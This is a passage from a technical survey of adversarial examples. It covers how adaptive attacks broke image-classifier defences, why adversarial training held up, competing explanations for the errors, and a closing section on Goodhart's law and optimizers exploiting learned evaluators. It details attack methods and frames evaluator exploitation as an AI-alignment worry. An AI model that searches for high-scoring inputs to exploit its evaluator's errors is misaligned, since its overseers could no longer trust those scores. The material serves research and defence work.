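and a modest random sample estimates the right-hand side well. Athalye and colleagues used this method, Expectation over Transformation, to reduce the accuracy of the defence to zero. They counted a picture as fooled only if the network erred on it ten times out of ten.

Another group of defences passed the picture through a long computation meant to make it look natural again. Gradients shrink or explode over so many stages. The approximation method broke PixelDefend, which used a model of natural pictures for the restoration. Defense-GAN, a similar system tested on MNIST, was only partly broken, with the best attack succeeding on 45% of pictures.

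| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the picture before classifying it | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
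| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The designers had some warning. When they attacked thermometer encoding with pictures crafted on a different network, accuracy fell to 67%, but their attack with full access left it at 80%. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well. The 30% accuracy is also lower than adversarial training achieves by itself, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

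### Adversarial training

The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed pictures. Mądry and colleagues had given it a precise goal in 2017, which is to choose the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

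The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the engineer's training against it.

For the inner search they used projected gradient descent, whose step from one version of the picture, $x^k$, to the next is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any number outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the step size was 2. Each round raises or lowers every number by 2, whichever increases the loss, then moves any number more than 8 from its original value back to that limit. After seven rounds the engineer updates the network's parameters using the perturbed pictures instead of the originals.

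It is not obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss, because changing the parameters may also change which perturbation is worst. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, covers the point. If $\delta^*$ is the change that maximises the loss, then under suitable conditions

$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y),$$

so the engineer can hold the worst change fixed while computing the update. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and the loss on perturbed pictures did fall consistently during training.

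| Test | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unaltered pictures | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest projected gradient descent | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |

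The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 random restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The results pass several checks for gradient masking. Attacks with many steps beat the one-step attack, and images crafted on a separately trained copy of the network reduced accuracy less than attacks with full access did. Those images left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 64.2% or higher.

Training against the attack raised the network's error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%. It also took eight gradient computations for each batch of pictures, seven for the attack steps and one for the parameter update, where ordinary training takes one. With the 40-step attack used on MNIST, the number was 41. The method also required large networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against the strong attack could end up giving the same label to every picture, although ordinary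 training would have made it accurate. Their best CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times as wide as the standard one.

The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step perturbations with a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Goodfellow's early success came from training and testing on the same one-step attack, so it is weak evidence of general resistance.

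Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims, and the CIFAR-10 network was still 47% accurate under their attacks. They also noted that other researchers had found the method hard to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

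### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers responded to these criticisms by adding adaptive tests to their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They defeated all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own.

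The defence k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose. Its network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

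Another defence tried to detect altered pictures by adding random noise and measuring how the network's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that some standard attacks stop just across the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the label back, while others push the network to abnormally high confidence. They instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 10% or 17% of attacks, depending on its settings. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, though it still flagged some ordinary pictures by mistake.

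In a third paper the designers combined many networks in the manner of an error-correcting code and reported 57% accuracy under attack. They also reported almost 40% with a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker change every number by half the brightness range. They took the decline as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy that high was evidence for it. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier choosing among ten classes can do much better than 10%. The gradients were unstable because the program applied a succession of exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations, attacked the scores directly and brought accuracy below 5%.

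No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but they had to understand each defence well enough to choose what to optimise. They sent their results to all the designers before publication, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

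### A score against fixed attacks

These failures have a common form, which can be stated exactly. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that a designer runs, and let $a(x)$ be the altered picture that attack $a$ produces from $x$. If every attack respects the budget, the designer measures

$$\rho_A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A}L(\theta,a(x),y)\Big]\le\rho(\theta),$$

where $\rho$ is the worst-case loss. A designer can lower $\rho_A$ by lowering $\rho$, which is real robustness, or by widening the gap between them, which is gradient masking. The score alone does not distinguish the two.

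A defence's score against a fixed set of attacks is an average-case measure. It is a sound estimate of accuracy on pictures drawn from the usual source and altered by those attacks, and defensive distillation did stop the attacks that its designers ran. But the score does not show how the defence will perform against an attacker who studies it before choosing a method, just as accuracy on unaltered pictures does not show how a network will perform against an attacker who alters them. The comparison is imperfect because gradient attacks search for errors in the particular network under test, which makes them harder to pass than an ordinary test. Even so, the designer chose the search method in advance, without reference to the defence.

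The way a designer combines results can also hide errors. If two attacks each fool the network on half of the pictures, a designer who reports them separately will claim 50% accuracy, but if they fool it on different halves, an attacker who can use either will succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it.

### A defence from 2024

The pattern returned after the standard tests had become much stronger. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also uses the predictions of its intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still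 classifying it as a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one overconfident layer cannot determine the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their network with AutoAttack, the fixed suite of strong attacks used in the RobustBench ranking. They reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. They also showed that attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, an effect earlier researchers had observed in robust networks. Their paper distinguishes agreement with human judgement on most cases, which static tests usually probe, from agreement on all cases, which requires active probing.

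Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code, which did not include the largest networks, and obtained 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. They then adapted the attack in stages:

| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
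| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations crafted with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with another adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures come from 100 images per data set and vary by two or three points between runs, which is small compared with the drop. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while crafting the perturbations, then restoring it for the test. The average gave the attack a usable gradient, and the resulting images also fooled the complete defence.

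A separate check could have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the network and retrained it so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the code from the original evaluation found only 60%.

The first version of the critics' evaluation also contained an error. Each stage of the attack measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version, which saves the final pictures and tests them with a separate program. Claims that a defence has been broken need checking too, but they are easier to check than claims that a defence works, because anyone can measure the size of the change and look at the label.

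### Which methods held up

Zhang and colleagues write that defences supported only by experiment, apart from those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception". Two counts lie behind that judgement. Athalye and colleagues examined every qualifying paper at one conference, so seven in nine is a fair measure of how often that year's accepted defences depended on masking. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate in the field, though they did report every defence they selected, whatever the result. They also caution that a weak evaluation does not prove an idea worthless, since some version of it might still add robustness.

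Adversarial training withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked, so the failures of other defences do not show that robust classifiers are impossible to train. It may have succeeded because its designers searched for errors throughout training, using an attack strong enough that other gradient methods did little better. They also claimed less than many of their competitors, reporting that their CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Later researchers reduced that error rate considerably.

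The evidence for adversarial training is still that attacks have failed to defeat it. Mądry and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than theirs. Two other approaches that have held up come with proofs. Certification computes a lower bound on a network's robustness. Randomized smoothing trains a network on noisy pictures and classifies each new picture by a vote over many noisy copies of it, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Unlike the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reported, a correctly proved bound cannot be lowered by a better attack.

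## Why accurate classifiers have these errors, 2018 to 2020

By 2018 researchers had a training method that reduced adversarial errors, but they did not agree on why accurate classifiers make them. One possible explanation was the linear argument of 2014, in which many tiny changes add up across thousands of pixels. Two defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, relied on another guess, that altered pictures fall outside the range of natural ones and that moving them back would remove the error. Adaptive attacks got through both defences.

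The cause of these errors also affects how to interpret a high test score, though the score is accurate under either explanation. If the errors are rare but geometry places them close to nearly all inputs, people misjudged what the score implied. If classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see, the score measured how well those patterns predict the labels, and people did not know this.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

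Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, built a simple problem in which they knew the right answer for every input. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from, and the point's distance from the centre always gives the answer.

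"Adversarial Spheres" (2018) describes a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. It was then attacked with projected gradient descent, which moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so every point the attack visited was a legitimate input with a known label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. On this problem, at least, adversarial examples lie within the range of natural inputs.

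A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still be wrong about the task. It computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where $z$ is the input after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are coefficients that depend on the network's parameters. It answers "inner sphere" when the sum is below 1. The network is right on every input exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on 50 million points they all did. After training on one million points, the network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper's text counts 325 and a figure caption counts 394.) A typical point spreads its length evenly over the 500 axes, so the sum comes out close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker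 only has to move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too high. Gilmer and colleagues put the error rate on random points at about one in $10^{20}$, far beyond the reach of any random test.

Training could even create such errors. When the researchers trained this network from settings with no errors, the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

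An error region this small can lie near almost every point because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator. Take the 1% of points on a sphere of radius 1 that lie closest to the north pole. In three dimensions, this cap begins at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In $n$ dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 when $n=500$. The cap must then extend down to a height of 0.104 to contain 1% of the points, so a point on the equator is only about 0.104 away from it.

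A cap is also the most favourable case. By a classical theorem, no other error region of the same size keeps its distance from typical points as well as a cap does. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error therefore satisfies, approximately,

$$d\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for 99%. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises the limit on $d$ only from 0.10 to 0.23. The limit holds for any classifier, however it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the distances they measured came close to the limit, so moving errors much further away on the spheres requires making far fewer of them.

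The same calculation gave a different result for pictures of MNIST digits. A hypothetical error region, constructed to cover 1% of the digits, lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, so an error region at the far end of one of them can be far from most digits. The geometry therefore allowed errors to be much farther away than the network's were. Mądry's results support this, since adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks much harder to attack even though their error rate on unaltered pictures went up.

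Other theorems of the period set limits on every possible classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that, if a class of points on a high-dimensional sphere is not too small, almost every point on the sphere is close to it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues object that a similar theorem by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues applies equally to human vision, although people easily recognise the altered pictures. They also suspect that the spheres problem is difficult because of the networks Gilmer's team used, since it has only one quantity to learn. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a result that supports this suspicion, a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, attacked or not, after a modest amount of training data. The method works because two random points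 on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are further from each other and from points on the inner sphere.

### Errors in heavy noise

The limit on the spheres depends on the classifier's error rate, which for good image classifiers is low on ordinary pictures but much higher on noisy ones. Szegedy's team had found that random noise of the same size as a crafted change does almost no harm. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested noise many times larger and found that the error rate it causes predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

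Suppose that a classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in a picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the distance to it must be

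$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and errors on 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 0.23 from the original picture, so there is an error at about that distance. The noisy copies are much further away, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and the noise therefore has an L2 size of about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}=5.54$.

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then compared the distance the formula predicted with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors further away than predicted. The formula can also be inaccurate for individual pictures. An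 ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle, from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found one at 0.024.

This result means that an average-case test, which averages over random draws, can give information about nearby errors if it uses heavy noise. Ford's team also ran this test on ImageNet defences that masked gradients, including random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so their designers could have found the problem without inventing a new attack. The test can also miss real improvements in robustness. Mądry's MNIST network resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate in noise. One kind of robustness also does not guarantee another. Adversarial training lowered accuracy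 on CIFAR-10 pictures with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The noise result does not explain why the classifiers err in noise, an objection that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. To explain the errors, they claim that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, that classifiers use these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label, and that an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

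They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget,

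$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training takes account only of the first.

Their main experiment tests whether the small changes in adversarial examples carry real information about the classes. On CIFAR-10 it went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 training pictures.
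2. For each training picture they chose a new label. In one version they drew it at random. In the other they always took the next class in the list, so that every dog became a frog.
3. They altered each picture by projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps, until the network gave it the new label. The picture still looked like a dog.
4. They stored the altered picture with its new label, which to a person looks like a mistake.
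5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, in the ordinary way.
6. They tested the new network on the original test pictures, unaltered and with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
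| Altered, new label is always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The result with fixed labels is more striking, because a network that learned from the visible shapes in the training pictures would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned to recognize frogs from the tiny changes, and those changes must contain something that real frogs share.

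In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set so that it held mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. For each picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until that network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures by the ordinary method, without attacks. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures in the same way using an ordinarily trained network.

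| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | Attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, the network trained on images rebuilt from the robust network had an accuracy under attack that levelled off at about 48%, with attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Changing the training data was enough to make a network fairly robust, though much less robust than adversarial training makes it.

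The feature account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, since networks trained on the same kind of data should pick up the same faint patterns. The team trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

On this account, the classifier scored well because the faint patterns it used also occur in the test pictures, not because of overfitting. A held-out test cannot show which patterns a classifier uses, because the faint and visible patterns point to the same label in pictures from the usual source.

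### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a set of critiques and replies introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). Several of the critics had repeated or extended the experiments, and none disputed that the new networks learn.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that step 3 leaves faint traces of visible features in the pictures, so that a picture pushed towards "frog" comes to look very slightly like a frog. For the randomly labelled pictures, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to such traces. This weakens the random-label result but does not overturn it. It matters much less for the fixed-label result, where the original visible features are far stronger than any trace and all predict the wrong class.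 Ilyas and colleagues cite his estimate and describe the effect as small, which understates it if a quarter of the accuracy depends on it.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. Combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a mixture that counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no new information. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but answer that such mixtures could not have produced their results, because a network trained only on the fragile part would have learned nothing about real pictures.

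Another critique, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the experiment as a form of distillation. It argues that the labels come from the first network's predictions, so a second network that fits enough of them will imitate the first, including its ability to classify ordinary pictures. The original team replied that the second network cannot be copying the first one's parameters, because the effect appears across different network designs. They added that if it is copying the features the first network uses, that is what they had claimed.

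Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the most important objection. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with their new labels did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. These errors are specific to one classifier and do not reflect anything in the data. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such errors exist and say that their findings do not exclude other causes. They argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep classifiers vulnerable unless training discourages their use. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that not every network will necessarily learn these features, since some may be learnable only by certain network designs.

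The exchange therefore does not fully support the paper's title. Some adversarial examples exploit real patterns and others exploit quirks, but the experiments do not measure how many of the errors an attacker would ordinarily find are of each kind. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* contrasts two accounts of gradient descent, which can both be true of the same network. In the feature account, gradient descent is "too smart". In the spheres account, it is too dumb, because it settles for a warped boundary whose errors happen to average out.

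### Too few examples

Under attack, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 could classify every training picture correctly but only 47% of the test pictures. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that robust networks were failing to generalise, and asked how many examples robust learning needs.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (2018) studied two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. One class is centred on a vector $\theta$, whose entries have size about 1, and the other on $-\theta$. Every entry of a point also has random noise of typical size $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise when $\sigma$ is large, but over many entries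 the noise tends to cancel while the signal from $\theta$ adds up, and the error rate is at most 1%.

The same classifier is easy to attack, for the reason given in the linear argument. An attacker who may move each entry by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, which is roughly $\epsilon d\sigma$ because the noise dominates them. The signal is worth about $d$. The attack therefore succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds roughly $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the learner can withstand the attack when

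$$n\gtrsim\epsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

leaving out constants. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any method has an error rate near one half under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Robust learning can thus need about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. For a CIFAR-10 picture $\sqrt d$ is 55.

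The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example again suffices for a robust classifier. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. On CIFAR-10, as expected, it made no significant difference. This difference between the datasets may be why so many defences looked good on MNIST. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered pictures stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did as training examples were added, as the theory also predicts.

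More training data can make classifiers more robust, and not all of it needs labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into a part that measures wrong answers and a part that measures whether answers change under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and adding unlabelled pictures improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a lack of data does not seem to be the whole explanation. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers.

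### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a task on which even unlimited data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input number equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ numbers is random, with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

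Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. Each weak number alone predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on the average. But an attacker who can move each number by $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

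No cleverer classifier escapes the choice. After the attack, a typical input has a first number that agrees with its true label and weak numbers that point the other way. That is exactly what an unaltered input of the opposite class looks like in the 5% of cases where its first number is wrong. An accurate classifier has to follow the weak numbers in those cases, so it will follow them under attack too. If its overall error rate is $\delta$, it can err on at most a share $\delta/0.05=20\delta$ of those rare inputs, and it can be right under attack on no more than about that share of the typical ones. The exact bound is

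$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ for $p=0.95$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The construction proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be inherent in a task, but not that it is inherent in recognising objects. People seem to be a counterexample, since they are accurate and small pixel changes rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may depend on such patterns and lose accuracy when trained not to use them. A task described by Ilyas and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, shows that fragile features alone do not force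 a trade-off. The task has such features, yet one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on it. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one.

Measurements show a persistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness but cannot establish that it is necessary. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones misclassified images after smaller changes. Tsipras's team found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful, which is hard to explain by a shortage of data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The robust classifiers' average loss of accuracy on unaltered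 pictures ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data set and the size of perturbation allowed. Only two of them beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Eight years of work have therefore not removed the trade-off, although a better training method still could.

### Causes still in dispute

Some newer work looks again at the network, rather than the data, as the source of these errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, a network's tendency to represent more features than it has units by letting several features share each unit. Features that share units interfere with each other, and a small change to the input could exploit the interference. Such errors would be common in every network without reflecting any useful pattern in the pictures. This account has to explain why a network trained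 on relabelled adversarial examples can classify real photographs, perhaps by showing that different networks pack their features together in similar ways. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still focuses on the data, and attributes the loss of accuracy to shortcuts that hold in the training conditions and fail elsewhere. It deals more with changed conditions than with altered pixels.

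Three findings from 2018 to 2020 seem secure: classifiers use predictive patterns that people cannot see, some adversarial examples exploit no such pattern, and a classifier with a very low error rate can still make errors close to almost every input. None of the proposed explanations implies a fault in the test scores themselves. They imply different remedies, because more data, a different training objective and a more accurate classifier would each help under some explanations but not others. They also leave open how much each cause contributes in a real image network, and whether a machine could learn a classifier that matches the best accuracy on photographs and resists small changes as well as people do.

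## Two forecasts about removing the errors, 2018

The disagreement over causes mattered in practice because people who expect to build powerful AI systems through training want to know whether errors like these will go away. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent figures in AI alignment, made opposite forecasts. Both forecasts reflected an older worry about what happens when a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want.

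### Goodhart's law and learned evaluators

Goodhart's law says that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once it is optimized for. The page *Goodhart's Law*, on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates it with a story about a Soviet shoe factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced, so its managers switched to making large numbers of tiny, useless ones.

In AI the proxy is often a learned evaluator, a trained model whose output serves to judge other inputs, plans or behaviour. Write $V(x)$ for the true value of a plan $x$, $s(x)$ for the evaluator's score and $e(x)$ for the evaluator's error, so that

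$$s(x)=V(x)+e(x).$$

A program that picks the plan with the highest score selects for a high sum of true value and error, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much of it is error.

A proxy can still be useful when it contains errors. Suppose the true value $V$ and the error $e$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 random plans then scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is real value. The best of a million scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is real. The chosen plan's real value is lower than its score, an effect called the winner's curse, but searching more plans still finds better ones. If instead the true value can never exceed 1 while the errors have no limit, the top score keeps rising as the search widens, and the part above 1 is always error.

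Sören Mind (2017) connected this to the image results in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a comment on the explanatory website Arbital. Mind wrote that if the evaluator is a neural network and an AI can adjust the state of the world to raise the network's output, the outcome is "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". The main requirement is an input with many numbers to adjust. Picking the best of $n$ data points is then a crude, evolutionary version of an image attack.

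### The argument in four premises

Zack M. Davis gave a compact version of the resulting argument in 2024, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He imagined a function that judges whether an action looks good and is almost always right on natural inputs. Such a function, he wrote, "isn't safe if you use it to drive an enormous search" for highly optimized inputs. Written out in steps, the argument is:

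1. A learned evaluator can be right on nearly all typical inputs.
2. Errors remain outside them.
3. A strong optimizer that uses the evaluator searches for high scores, not for typical inputs.
4. Such a search finds the errors.

Therefore an evaluator's success on average does not predict how it will behave under optimization pressure.

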